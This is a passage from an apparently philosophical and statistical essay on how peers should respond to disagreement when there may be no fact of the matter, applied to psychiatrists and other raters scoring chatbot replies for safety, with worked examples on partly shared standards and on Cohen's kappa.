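Wright's own solution is to accept the proof but deny that it is a problem. He thinks that in matters of taste, when I call your opinion "false", I am only saying that I disagree with it, without implying that you have done anything wrong. He concludes that neither of us has to lose confidence merely because the other disagrees.

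Wright also describes how dissent can matter when there is no fact to settle the question. Patrick is on a roller coaster and says that the ride is terrific fun. Then he sees his companions' frozen, grey faces and retreats to saying that he is enjoying it, anyway. On Wright's account, a substantial lack of agreement can defeat the general claim without affecting the personal one. Patrick makes a narrower claim with the same confidence, rather than concluding that the ride is moderately fun. A rater whose colleagues nearly all disagree with her could likewise replace "this reply is unsafe" with "this reply lacks the disclaimer I require".

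### Better and worse judges

Realists can accept the proof. They think one of the two psychiatrists is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which, so the case for meeting in the middle applies just as it does in the dinner example.

Realists have difficulty explaining why arguments about painting seem so different from arguments about arithmetic. They might say that Olivia and Felicity are both justified in their beliefs, although one of them is wrong. But Baker (2014) points out in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement* that the same can happen with the price of milk. If a reliable friend tells Dave that a pint costs 50p and Eve has seen it on sale for 60p, both may be justified, yet nobody would deny that there is a fact about the price.

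Baker develops a different view, based on David Hume's essay on taste, in which the authorities are ideal critics, who have delicate taste, practice, good sense, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. In Baker's version, a claim about art is true if all the ideal critics who have judged it accept it, false if they all reject it, and neither if they are split. He then changes step 4 of the proof to say that it is a mistake to believe a claim about art that no ideal critic believes, though believing one that isn't true need not be a mistake.

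This allows some disagreements to be faultless but not others. Ideal critics probably split over whether Mozart is a better composer than Beethoven, so either opinion is acceptable. Presumably none of them thinks "Three Blind Mice" is better than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, so someone who thinks this is at fault. A simple relativist has to say that person isn't at fault, provided the nursery rhyme really is better by their own standard. This is awkward for relativism about safety too, because most of us think a rater who passes a reply encouraging a suicidal user to go ahead has made a mistake, whatever the rater's standard is.

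Baker says that if you discover some ideal critic rejects your opinion, you learn only that the opinion is optional, which is no reason to give it up or even to become less confident in it. But a real rater doesn't know what ideal critics would say, and a peer's dissent is some evidence of what they would say.

Suppose Anna and Ben rate a reply, and before they do, it is equally likely that ideal critics would all pass it, all fail it, or split. If the critics would agree, Anna and Ben each match them 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the critics would split, Anna and Ben are each equally likely to say pass or fail, again independently. Anna says pass and Ben says fail.

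| | Critics all pass it | Critics all fail it | Critics split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone rates it | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After Anna's pass | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| After Ben's fail | 28% | 28% | 44% |

Learning Ben's verdict lowers the chance that Anna's own verdict is acceptable from 87 per cent to 72, so she has some reason to reconsider. In the restaurant, that chance would fall to 50 per cent. The chance that Ben's verdict is acceptable rises from 47 per cent to 72. The disagreement is evidence that good judges differ on this case, so it should increase Anna's tolerance of Ben's opinion more than it reduces her trust in her own.

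### Carter's argument

The most direct discussion of whether peers should conciliate when truth is relative comes from Carter, in *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*. Libby says that the comedian Bob Saget is funny. Eunice, a colleague she respects, says that he isn't. Carter's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If two people can disagree about something, they can disagree about it as peers.
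2. When people who recognise each other as peers disagree about a matter of taste, each should revise her opinion.
3. That makes sense only if, before they disagree, peers ought to think each other equally likely to be right.
4. Peers are people with equal evidence and equal ability. Libby and Eunice have watched the same programmes, read the same books on humour, and are equally intelligent.
5. If relativism is true, being right also depends on the judge's standard, and people with equal evidence and ability may have different standards.
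6. So, if relativism is true, Libby and Eunice can be peers without having to think each other equally likely to be right.
7. So, if relativism is true, their disagreement never requires either of them to revise her opinion.

Step 7 contradicts step 2. Carter concludes that we should doubt whether relativists have described a disagreement at all. That would be a serious problem for relativists, because their main advantage over contextualists was supposed to be explaining how people disagree about taste.

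He thinks the problem is even worse when one person has more expertise than the other. Suppose Eunice has studied comedy for decades and Libby has seen one episode of one show. Ordinarily, a novice who disagrees with an expert should move at least some way towards the expert's opinion. But if relativism is true, Eunice's superior knowledge doesn't give her a superior sense of humour, so Libby need not move at all. By the same reasoning, a junior psychiatrist could defer to a senior one about how a reply is likely to affect a patient, but would have no reason to adopt her standard for judging replies just because she is senior.

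The word "never" in step 7 is too strong. Peers may have different standards, but it doesn't follow that they always do. Carter says that Eunice typically shares Libby's sense of humour. If so, Eunice's failure to laugh is some evidence that Libby has misjudged Saget even by her own standard, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the standard they share. The argument shows only that being a peer, in Carter's sense, isn't enough to make someone's disagreement evidence of a mistake.

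With that correction, the steps can support a different conclusion. Carter assumes that real disagreements sometimes require people to revise their opinions, and objects that disagreements, as relativism describes them, don't. But someone already convinced that relativism is true of comedy can accept steps 3 to 6, reject step 2, and conclude that Libby may keep her opinion. Wright, who isn't a relativist, thinks this is the right attitude to any disagreement that really is faultless. If nobody is at fault, a peer's different opinion has no bearing on whether something is wrong with yours.

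On both readings, a peer's disagreement alone does not require a convinced relativist to revise her judgement. The readings differ on whether this result is so implausible that she should give up relativism. Carter leaves open whether his argument is enough to refute relativism.

To choose between the readings, we need to know whether step 2 is more believable than relativism about the subject. Carter supports step 2 by grouping taste with politics, religion and philosophy, as controversial subjects that conciliationists often use as examples, but this is weak support. Philosophers who disagree about free will should be less confident because at least one of them is probably wrong, and whether anyone is wrong about Bob Saget is what is in dispute. Carter also considers the point that people who argue about art usually stick to their opinions, and replies that they may be unreasonable to do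 so. That may be true, but he then needs some other reason to think that they should move towards the middle.

Step 2 is more believable about morality. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, observes that disagreeing about whether eating animals is wrong seems to give people a reason to reconsider, while disagreeing about whether licorice is tasty doesn't. Sarkissian and colleagues told students that a classmate and someone else disagreed about a serious moral transgression, and asked them to rate, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), whether at least one of the two must be wrong. In one experiment, the average was 4.4 when the other person came from an isolated warrior culture, and 3.2 when it was an extraterrestrial whose main goal was to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

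Sodoma takes these middling answers to suggest that moral disagreement across cultures can, but need not, show that somebody has made a mistake. She admits that the students may just have had no clear opinion. A survey can also only show whether people think moral standards can be mistaken, not whether they can be. The second question seems to be the one that matters, because if one standard can be better than another, Rater C's may be better than Rater A's, and Rater A has a reason to think again. She has no such reason if standards merely differ, as senses of humour seem to.

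### Arguing about the standard

Sodoma thinks that standards can be better or worse even if relativism is true. Suppose two people can both see a man's height, but one says he is tall and the other says he isn't. They are arguing about how tall someone should have to be to count as "tall". The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Colleagues who share an office may argue in this way about what counts as cold, and legislators about who counts as rich for tax purposes. One of Plunkett and Sundell's examples is a dispute about whether waterboarding is torture. It is torture under the United Nations' definition but not under the US Department of Justice's, so both sides can be speaking truly if they use different definitions. The dispute still matters, because one definition may be better than the other.

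Sodoma applies this idea to moral disputes between communities. People use words like "wrong" to decide how to treat others and what to hold each other responsible for, and a community's standard for "wrong" can serve these purposes well or badly. If two communities' standards serve these purposes equally well, the disagreement is faultless. If one standard serves them better, the people with the worse standard have made a kind of mistake, even though what they say is true by that standard. You can't rule out beforehand that your community has the worse standard, so the disagreement gives you a reason to reconsider.

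One objection is that people who argue about eating animals will deny that they are arguing about a word. Sodoma replies that speakers can be wrong about how their language works, and that a dispute about a word can also be about something important. The objection is even weaker for raters, who often know that they are arguing about what the rubric should require. Sodoma writes about communities with different moral norms, whereas Raters A and C belong to the same profession, but her explanation requires only that the two sides use different standards.

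Sodoma says that these disagreements have "epistemic significance", but it seems more accurate to say that they give people a practical reason to use a different standard, not evidence that a verdict is false. At dinner, my friend's answer of $45 is evidence that my answer of $43 is wrong, whereas Rater C's 2 is hardly evidence that Rater A's 4 is wrong by Rater A's standard. It does give them a reason to ask which standard they should use, and that depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to catch replies that leave users thinking they have talked to a therapist, Rater C's demand for an explicit disclaimer looks sensible. If it is meant to catch replies that keep people away from proper care, Rater A's standard looks better.

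Part of the disagreement is still factual. Two psychiatrists can be peers about whether disclaimers correct users' false beliefs. If they disagree about that, each should become less confident that her own standard works better, for the reasons Christensen gives. If they disagree about what the standards should achieve, there may again be no fact to settle the matter.

You can also have a practical reason to adopt a colleague's standard even if it is no better than yours. Drivers in a country need to keep to the same side of the road, and either side will do. Likewise, some evaluations can't compare two chatbots properly unless the raters apply the same standard to both. This gives a rater a reason to adopt her colleague's standard, or her colleague a reason to adopt hers, but it gives neither of them a reason to choose a standard in between.

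### What would the middle be?

A pass-or-fail verdict has no middle, so a rater could only split her confidence between the two verdicts, as the friends at dinner did between their two answers. To do that, she needs something to be unsure about. Libby has watched Bob Saget many times and knows that he makes her laugh. If relativism is true, dropping to 50 per cent confidence that he is funny would mean doubting whether he is funny by her own standard, and Eunice may have given her little reason to doubt that. If expressivism is true, there is a kind of middle, because attitudes vary in strength and Libby could try to like Saget less, but it is hard to see why she should.

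Moving to the middle of a five-point scale can mean adopting a third standard that nobody holds. In a simplified version of the two psychiatrists' standards, Rater A gives a 4 to any reply that refers the user to a professional, and a 2 to any other. Rater C gives a 4 to any reply that discloses that it comes from an AI, and a 2 to any other.

| What the reply contains | Rater A | Rater C | Midpoint |
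|---|---|---|---|
| Referral and disclosure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Referral only | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Disclosure only | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The midpoints imply that a referral and a disclosure are equally valuable, and that either one makes up for half of what is missing. Neither rater believes this, since Rater A thinks a reply with only a referral is clearly better than one with only a disclosure, and Rater C thinks the reverse. Averages of real experts' scores can also imply a view that none of the experts holds.

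The midpoint isn't even reliably moderate. If a reply needs a 3 to pass, the midpoint passes everything that either rater would pass, so it is more lenient than both. If a reply needs a 4, the midpoint passes only what both raters would pass, so it is stricter than both. Whoever sets the pass mark therefore decides, perhaps without realising it, whether the compromise is lenient or strict.

Some disagreements about standards have a sensible middle. If one person wants the office at 19 degrees and another wants it at 23, both might accept 21. If two raters differ only in how likely serious harm must be before they fail a reply, and one says 5 per cent and the other 15, they could both use 10. Each might prefer that to the other's threshold. But this would be a bargain, since neither has learned that 10 per cent is correct, and there are reasons for choosing a threshold that don't depend on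 where they started. For example, if letting a harmful reply through is about nineteen times as bad as blocking a harmless one, they should both use 5 per cent.

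## How much weight should a colleague with a different standard get?

A colleague who applies a different standard from yours can still catch your mistakes. Suppose Rater A gives a reply a 4 because it seems to recommend professional help, and Rater C gives it a 2. Rater A rereads the reply and finds that it only suggests talking to "someone you trust". By Rater A's own standard, it deserves a 2. Rater C may have scored it low because it lacks a disclaimer, which Rater A doesn't care about, but the low score still prompted Rater A to reread the reply.

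Raters also make other mistakes, such as clicking the wrong number or applying a standard they haven't thought through. Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, describe something like the second mistake in ethics. Ulf is a utilitarian who admits that he might be wrong. He may partly mean that he might give up utilitarianism if he knew more of the arguments, imagined the alternatives better, or had more coherent beliefs. He can mean this even if there are no moral facts. If a thoughtful friend rejects utilitarianism, that is some evidence that Ulf would too after more thought, and the evidence is stronger if the two tend to think alike.

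A rater's considered verdict is the score she would give, by her own standard, after rereading a reply and thinking it through. A colleague's score deserves weight to the extent that it helps the rater predict that verdict.

### A model of a partly shared standard

This model is an invented illustration, but it uses standard statistics. Two raters each have a considered verdict on every reply. Across many replies, each rater's considered verdicts have a variance of 1, so on a five-point scale they typically lie about a point from the average. The score a rater records is her considered verdict plus a random error with variance s, and the two raters' errors are independent. The correlation between their considered verdicts is r. If r is 1, the raters would always agree on reflection, so they share a standard. If r is 0, knowing one rater's considered verdict doesn't help you predict the other's.

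Measure every score as a distance from the average. My best estimate of my own considered verdict is then

w₁ × my score + w₂ × my colleague's score

To find the weights, we require that neither score could help to predict whatever error remains in the estimate. This gives two equations:

(1 + s)w₁ + r·w₂ = 1
r·w₁ + (1 + s)w₂ = r

and their solution is

w₁ = (1 + s − r²) / ((1 + s)² − r²)
w₂ = sr / ((1 + s)² − r²)

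Suppose s is 0.5, the average score is 3, I give a reply a 4 and my colleague gives it a 2.

| Correlation between our considered verdicts (r) | Weight on my score | Weight on my colleague's | Estimate of my considered verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 3.50 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 3.67 |

The weights add up to less than 1 because a score far from the average is probably partly an error. Even without a colleague, I should expect my considered verdict to be closer to 3.67 than to 4.

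My colleague's score should get the same weight as mine only in the top row, where we share a standard completely. Its weight falls quickly as the correlation between our standards drops. At a correlation of 0.5, it gets a fifth of the weight of mine, because it can mislead me either when he makes an error or when he correctly applies his own standard.

The right weight also depends on how careless I am. If I never made errors, s would be 0 and I could learn nothing about my considered verdict from a colleague with a different standard. If both of us were very careless, with s at 2 and r still at 0.5, his score should get more than a third of the weight of mine. The correlation can even be negative. If a film critic reliably loves what I hate, her praise is evidence that I will hate the film.

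Raters can estimate r by scoring some replies again after they have forgotten their first scores. In the model, a rater's two sets of scores correlate at 1/(1 + s) and her scores correlate with her colleague's at r/(1 + s), so dividing the second correlation by the first gives r. If her two sets of scores correlate at 0.67 with each other and at 0.33 with her colleague's, r is about 0.5 and they share a standard only partly. If both correlations are 0.33, r is 1, so they may share a standard fully but make a lot of mistakes.

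The model leaves out a good deal. It treats both raters as spreading their scores equally widely, but Rater C gave nearly every reply a 2 on boundaries. A 2 from Rater C is therefore very weak evidence about any particular reply, whereas a 4 would be strong evidence. The model also uses a single correlation for all replies, although two psychiatrists might agree about every reply that attempts a diagnosis and disagree about every reply that lacks a disclaimer. It doesn't include explanations, although "you missed the second line" is far more useful than a 2. Finally, its estimates are averages. If Rater A's considered verdict is either a 2 or a 4, depending on whether Rater A misread the referral, an estimate of 3.5 means only that the 4 is more likely.

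The model's largest omission is that it can't help me decide whether I ought to have a different standard. It takes my standard as given and estimates what I would conclude by it.

### Judges with different methods

Legal scholars disagree about whether judges should treat their methods as given. Textualists interpret a statute by the ordinary meaning of its words, and intentionalists by what the legislators meant to communicate. If a statute bans vehicles from a park, a textualist might conclude that bicycles are banned while an intentionalist concludes that they are allowed.

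The law professors William Baude and Ryan Doerfler think judges should give far more weight to the votes of "friends", who share their approach, than to those of "foes", who don't. A judge learns from a friend's disagreement that her own method might lead to a different result, whereas a foe's disagreement is "old news". They also say that the more similar two judges' methods are, the more reason each has to lose confidence when they disagree, which matches the pattern in the model.

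Houghton (2025), in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*, replies that this rules out opponents as peers by definition. He counts legal experts as peers if they are about equally rational, have access to the same evidence, and form their beliefs in the same broad way, by inferring what the law is from its sources. A textualist and an intentionalist can meet all three conditions. Baude and Doerfler also start by asking whether peers have access to the same evidence, but Houghton thinks they end up requiring peers to rely on the same evidence in the same way. He finds this too strict, because a physicist who favours general relativity and one who favours quantum mechanics give weight to different evidence, yet we would still call them peers.

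He then argues against steadfast judges from three principles:

1. Complete Evidence: a judge must consider all the evidence she is permitted to use.
2. Independence: she may use only evidence that doesn't depend on what is in dispute.
3. Peer Support: the number of peers who hold a view is evidence she is permitted to use.

A textualist can't ignore the intentionalists, because the first and third principles require her to take their opinion into account. She also can't dismiss them by arguing that textualism is correct, because they dispute that too, so the argument would beg the question.

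Both sides seem to be partly right, because a judge can be unsure both about which method is correct and about what her own method implies. Suppose a textualist is 95 per cent sure that textualism bans bicycles, and equally sure that intentionalism allows them. If she is certain of textualism, she is 95 per cent sure that bicycles are banned. She then learns that equally able judges are evenly split between the two methods, and her confidence in textualism drops to 50 per cent, so her confidence that bicycles are banned also drops to 50 per cent (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05).

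If an intentionalist colleague votes to allow bicycles, the judge learns almost nothing, because she expected it. But if an equally good textualist reads the statute as allowing bicycles, the judge should be only 50 per cent sure that textualism implies a ban. Her confidence that bicycles are banned then falls to about 28 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05). Baude and Doerfler are therefore right that a friend's dissent is more informative in a particular case. But a judge who has heard the old news about her foes should already have lost a lot of confidence, and their argument doesn't justify regaining it. Houghton answers the "old news" argument by saying that actual disagreement, unlike merely possible disagreement, is evidence of a mistake. That doesn't quite answer the argument, because textualists and intentionalists have actually disagreed for years.

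This calculation assumes that one of the two methods is correct. Houghton tries not to take sides on whether the law always has an answer, saying only that law, unlike aesthetics, doesn't seem to be much of a matter of taste. If there is no answer, his comparison with physicists is weaker, because physicists can hope that an experiment will eventually show which of them was right. Houghton also takes judges' equal votes as a sign that the legal system treats them as peers, but courts might give them equal votes because that is fair, or because nobody can agree on who is best.

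When experts are about evenly split on what the law is, Houghton thinks they should suspend belief about it. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, one of his examples, the judges disagreed about whether a man could inherit under the will of someone he had murdered, but they still had to decide the case. Houghton thinks suspending belief gives judges discretion to decide by what the law ought to be, as long as they respect the law they agree on. He prefers to describe them as not knowing the answer rather than as torn between two answers, because not knowing leaves them free to choose an outcome that neither side had proposed.

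Houghton also says that judges need not conciliate about how to use this discretion, because it isn't clear that they are peers about what the law *ought* to be. His argument for conciliation therefore doesn't extend to choosing a standard. By the same argument, the two psychiatrists would both have to admit that they don't know which score the rubric requires. They could then argue about what it should require, and neither would have to move towards the other's view just because they disagreed.

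For uneven splits, Houghton recommends changing one's confidence instead of suspending belief. In *Smith v. United States*, the judges divided six to three over whether bartering with a gun counts as using a firearm in a drug-trafficking crime. He suggests that the majority might lower their confidence from 1 to 0.66 and the minority from 1 to 0.33, although he admits that the right amount is unclear. It is unclear because the fraction of judges who hold a view isn't the probability that it is true. If each judge were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a split of six to three would make the majority's view more than 98 per cent likely. But if the judges on each side agreed only because they shared a method, each side's votes would count for little more than one vote, and the probability would be close to 50 per cent.

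### Disagreements about right and wrong

In ethics it is harder to stay neutral about whether there is an answer, since people who disagree about abortion may also disagree about whether there are any moral facts. If there are, conciliationism seems to have the alarming consequence that we should suspend judgement about a lot of morality. Vavova (2014) states the argument in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*: peers who disagree should suspend judgement, and peers disagree about a lot of morality.

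Elga denies that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate are usually peers, because they also disagree about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Independence requires you to set aside all these questions along with abortion itself, and Elga thinks you then have no basis for judging that your opponent is as likely as you are to be right about abortion.

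Elga points out that you can say what you think of Jennifer Lopez setting aside what you have read in the tabloids, but not setting aside your belief that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on it. Similarly, when a disagreement runs very deep, there may be "no fact of the matter" about what conciliationism tells you to believe. There could still be a fact about the disputed question itself, such as whether abortion is wrong.

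Vavova develops this reply with an example of three people who disagree with you about abortion. Ann agrees with you about every other moral question, Beth disagrees with you about many of them, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees with you about all of them. Ann's dissent should worry you most and Clarisse's least, because the more of your moral beliefs you have to set aside as disputed, the less reason you have left to think that the other person is as likely to be right as you are.

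You might object that you also have less reason to think that *you* are more likely to be right. Vavova's answer depends on how we state the independence principle. One version requires you to move unless you have independent reason to think you are the better judge. The other requires you to move only if you have independent reason to think the other person is at least as good. She rejects the first version because of Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything. You would have nothing left to show that you are the better judge, so you would have to give up all your beliefs, a general scepticism that has little to do with disagreement. On the second version, conciliationism gives you no reason to keep or abandon your beliefs in Zelda's case, so you have to look for one elsewhere.

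Vavova thinks you should suspend judgement in some cases, such as a purely moral disagreement with a friend who shares most of your outlook. She doesn't find this troubling, because hard moral questions involve unclear evidence and strong personal interests. A careful person shouldn't have been very confident even before the disagreement.

Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, thinks that Elga and Vavova excuse us too easily from giving weight to people who disagree with us. People who disagree about abortion still agree that slavery and torturing innocent people for fun are wrong. You may also respect the moral judgement of someone who disagrees with you fundamentally about animals but agrees with you about nearly everything else. This agreement gives you a reason to treat such people as peers, even after you set aside the disputed principle.

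In *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016), James Fritz argues that conciliationists face a dilemma when they decide how much of your reasoning a dispute covers. Suppose you and Beth disagree about abortion. If the dispute covers only abortion, you may cite her views on euthanasia, which you think are mistaken, as a reason to distrust her. This makes it very easy to be dogmatic, and how much you should listen to her will depend on how you describe the topic. If the dispute covers everything to do with the value of life, you must set aside her views on euthanasia, but you and she still agree that cruelty and theft are wrong, which gives you reason to trust her. Fritz concludes that, either way, conciliationists have to tell us to revise some of our most secure moral beliefs.

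The model of a partly shared standard doesn't need this boundary, because it uses the amount of overlap between two people's judgements. It also ranks the three critics as Vavova does, since Ann's considered verdicts correlate strongly with yours, Beth's less so, and Clarisse's hardly at all. But the ranking is easier to justify if there are no moral facts and you want to know what you would conclude on reflection, because Ann's similarity to you then makes her opinion useful. If there are moral facts, her agreement with you on everything else shows that she is reliable only if you are, and the two of you could share a bad moral outlook. Someone who believes in moral facts can't use this method to answer Fritz, because she wants to know more than what she herself would think.

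The lack of an independent check makes moral experts hard to identify too. Cosker-Rowland describes the argument that we can identify good weather forecasters from their past forecasts, but we can't look up whose purely moral judgements turned out to be correct. So we can't protect our moral beliefs from disagreement by showing that the experts agree with us. Jason Decker and Daniel Groll reply that a similar demand would undermine our knowledge that the Earth is millions of years old, because some creationists reject the experts and think that God planted the fossils. This shows that a check doesn't have to satisfy everybody. But having a check that a few people reject is still different from having no check at all, and safety raters may have none.

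#### Agreement as support

Kuespert argues in *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* that how much you trust someone's opinion should depend on how much you trusted them beforehand, not on whether they agree with you. So if a peer's disagreement can weaken a moral belief, a peer's agreement can strengthen it, which makes disagreement look less threatening. Disagreement only seems more important than agreement because people usually expect others to agree with them.

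The model supports this. If the correlation is 0.5 and I give a reply a 4, I should expect my colleague to give it about 3.33. If he gives it a 4, my estimate of my considered verdict rises from 3.67 to 3.75. If he gives it a 2, my estimate falls to 3.50. The second change is twice as large because a 2 is twice as far from 3.33 as a 4 is.

Kuespert also thinks that suspending judgement on a moral question should be temporary, since more agreement could restore one's confidence. In principle it could, but that depends on where the agreement comes from. People who grew up in the same town and went to the same church may agree without adding much to one another's evidence. And if there are no moral facts, widespread agreement can show me that I have applied my standard correctly, or that people find it useful, but not that it is true.

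#### Does steadfastness need a world without moral facts?

Some philosophers think that standing firm in a moral disagreement makes sense only if there are no moral facts. Fritz and McPherson compare two disagreements. In one, I believe that homosexuality is morally permissible and know that an enormous number of people disagree. In the other, I calculate that an 18 per cent tip on $45 is $8.10, and many of my friends say $8.20. It seems reasonable to stand firm about homosexuality and to lose confidence about the tip. The simple explanation is that there is a fact about the tip and none about the morality of homosexuality.

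Fritz and McPherson reject this explanation because plausible theories without objective moral facts still leave room for doubt. An expressivist has to make sense of the thought "I might be wrong about this", and if she can, someone else's disagreement can be evidence for it. A contextualist may discover that nearly every moral thinker she respects considers her standard for "wrong" seriously flawed and uses another one. This gives her a reason to doubt that she should be using her standard, even if she applies it perfectly. She would be wrong to follow the model here and treat the others' verdicts as uninformative because they come from a different standard. The important information is that so many good judges prefer that standard. But the argument assumes that one standard can be better than another.

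They suggest another explanation for standing firm. It would be morally awful to suspend judgement about homosexuality and let your doubts affect how you treated people. On this view, being steadfast is sometimes a moral virtue, whether or not there are moral facts. But people with terrible views can also admire themselves for standing firm. Cosker-Rowland quotes a neo-Nazi who said that her father's greatest gift to her was not caring what anybody else thought. Steadfastness is admirable in someone who is right about gay people, but a person trying to find out whether she is right can't use her own steadfastness as evidence that she is.

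### When you aren't sure there is a fact

Raters often can't tell whether there is a fact behind their disagreement, but they can still work out roughly how much it should worry them. Suppose you pass a reply and an equally good colleague fails it. Beforehand, you were 90 per cent sure that you had applied your own standard correctly. If there is a fact about whether the reply is acceptable, and the two of you are peers about it, there is now a 50 per cent chance that you have got it wrong. If there is no fact and your standards are unrelated, your colleague's verdict tells you nothing, and you should still be 90 per cent sure. If p is your confidence that there is a fact, then

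chance that you have made no mistake = 0.5p + 0.9(1 − p)

When p is 0.5, this comes to 70 per cent. Someone who is unsure about moral facts should therefore move part of the way.

But the disagreement may change p. Suppose a fact would be easy enough to see that each of you would get it right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If there is a fact, you would then disagree about only 18 per cent of replies. If there is no fact, and each of you passes half the replies by unrelated standards, you would disagree about 50 per cent. The disagreement is therefore evidence that there is no fact, and lowers p from 0.5 to about 0.26. If the fact is hard to see and each of you would get it right only 60 per cent of the time, you would disagree about 48 per cent of replies. That is so close to 50 that the disagreement is almost no evidence either way.

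| Your confidence beforehand that there is a fact | Chance you have made no mistake, if any fact is easy to see | Chance you have made no mistake, if any fact is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 69% | 60% |
| 50% | 79% | 70% |
| 25% | 86% | 80% |
| 0% | 90% | 90% |

The difference between the last two columns matters because a critic's disagreement doesn't by itself show that there was no fact to disagree about. It supports that conclusion only if disagreement would have been surprising had there been a fact. People often cite lasting disagreement among thoughtful people as a sign that morality has no facts, but a hard question with a correct answer would produce much the same disagreement.

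If your standards overlapped, your colleague's verdict would be some evidence that you had misapplied your own standard, so the 90 per cent might fall to 80. With p still at 0.5 after the disagreement, your chance of having made no mistake would then be 65 per cent. These figures also combine two kinds of mistake, getting a fact wrong and misapplying your own standard, and you may care more about one than the other.

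They also don't settle what you should do. Cosker-Rowland discusses the principle that you may do something only if you are justified in believing that it is permissible. A police officer at a shooting range shouldn't shoot if he can't rule out that a cleaner is behind the targets. A rater who is only 65 per cent sure that a reply is acceptable might likewise conclude that she shouldn't pass it. But the officer loses nothing by waiting, whereas blocking a good reply may leave a distressed person without help. If the rater can't be confident that blocking the reply is permissible either, the principle forbids both options.

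## How is disagreement between raters measured, and what does a low score show?

When two raters disagree about one reply, it helps to know how often they disagree, and about what. Measures of inter-rater agreement show how closely raters' ratings of the same items match. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but raters can agree by chance. Two people who flip coins instead of reading the replies will agree about half the time. If they chose at random from five equally likely labels, they would agree only about a fifth of the time, so 60 per cent agreement is poor on a pass-or-fail question but respectable on one with five labels.

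### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement you would expect if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as she actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

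Suppose Maya and Tom each label the same two sets of 100 chatbot outputs as safe or unsafe.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 80 | 45 |
| Both say unsafe | 5 | 40 |
| Only Maya says safe | 5 | 5 |
| Only Tom says safe | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Maya and Tom disagree on 15 of the 100 outputs in each set. In the first set, Maya calls 85 outputs safe and Tom calls 90 safe. By chance, they would both say "safe" 76.5 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.90) and both say "unsafe" 1.5 per cent of the time (0.15 × 0.10). So p_e is 0.78, and kappa is 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. In the second set, Maya calls 50 outputs safe and Tom calls 55 safe, so p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70.

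### Why rare harms lower kappa

Kappa also equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If both raters pass nearly everything, they would rarely disagree by chance, so even a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot. Maya and Tom disagreed 15 times in each set, but the number expected by chance was 22 in the first and 50 in the second.

The same thing happens with real raters. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined dogs for a defect in the eye's drainage angle and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88 per cent, but kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed almost every dog. In the researchers' hypothetical balanced version of the data, with 27 agreed passes, 26 agreed fails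 and the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative when agreement is high. If two raters both pass 90 of 100 outputs, and each fails five that the other passes, kappa is about −0.05.

The low kappa in Maya and Tom's first set, where harms are rare, is a fair warning if the evaluation is meant to find unsafe outputs. They gave 25 "unsafe" verdicts between them in that set, and only 10 of those (40 per cent) were on outputs that both of them failed. In the second set it was 80 out of 95 (84 per cent). The prevalence-and-bias-adjusted kappa, which is twice the proportion of agreement minus one, hides this difference because it is 0.70 for both sets. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each label, and treat the adjusted figure as an aid to interpreting kappa, not a replacement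 for it.

A low kappa doesn't show that the raters are bad at their job. Suppose there is a fact about which outputs are unsafe, and two raters each classify 90 per cent of unsafe outputs and 90 per cent of safe ones correctly, with independent errors. They will agree on 82 per cent of outputs no matter what proportion is unsafe, but kappa will vary a great deal with that proportion.

| Share of outputs that are unsafe | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa |
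|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 |

Kappa therefore depends on both the raters and the test set. A company could raise its raters' kappa without training them, by adding obviously harmful outputs to the test. This makes it risky to compare kappas when harm was more common in one evaluation than in another. A rare label doesn't always produce a low kappa, though. The two vets also passed most of the right eyes, but they agreed on six fails and disagreed on only one of the 58 eyes, and kappa was 0.91.

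Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) raise a different objection in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, that kappa can be higher when raters are unequally strict. Suppose two raters both pass 40 outputs, both fail 20 and disagree on 40. If each rater fails 20 of the disputed outputs, kappa is 0.17. If one rater fails all 40, kappa rises to 0.29, because raters whose pass rates differ this much would agree less often by chance. The higher score is odd if you want to know whether one rater could stand in for the other, since unequal strictness makes them less interchangeable.

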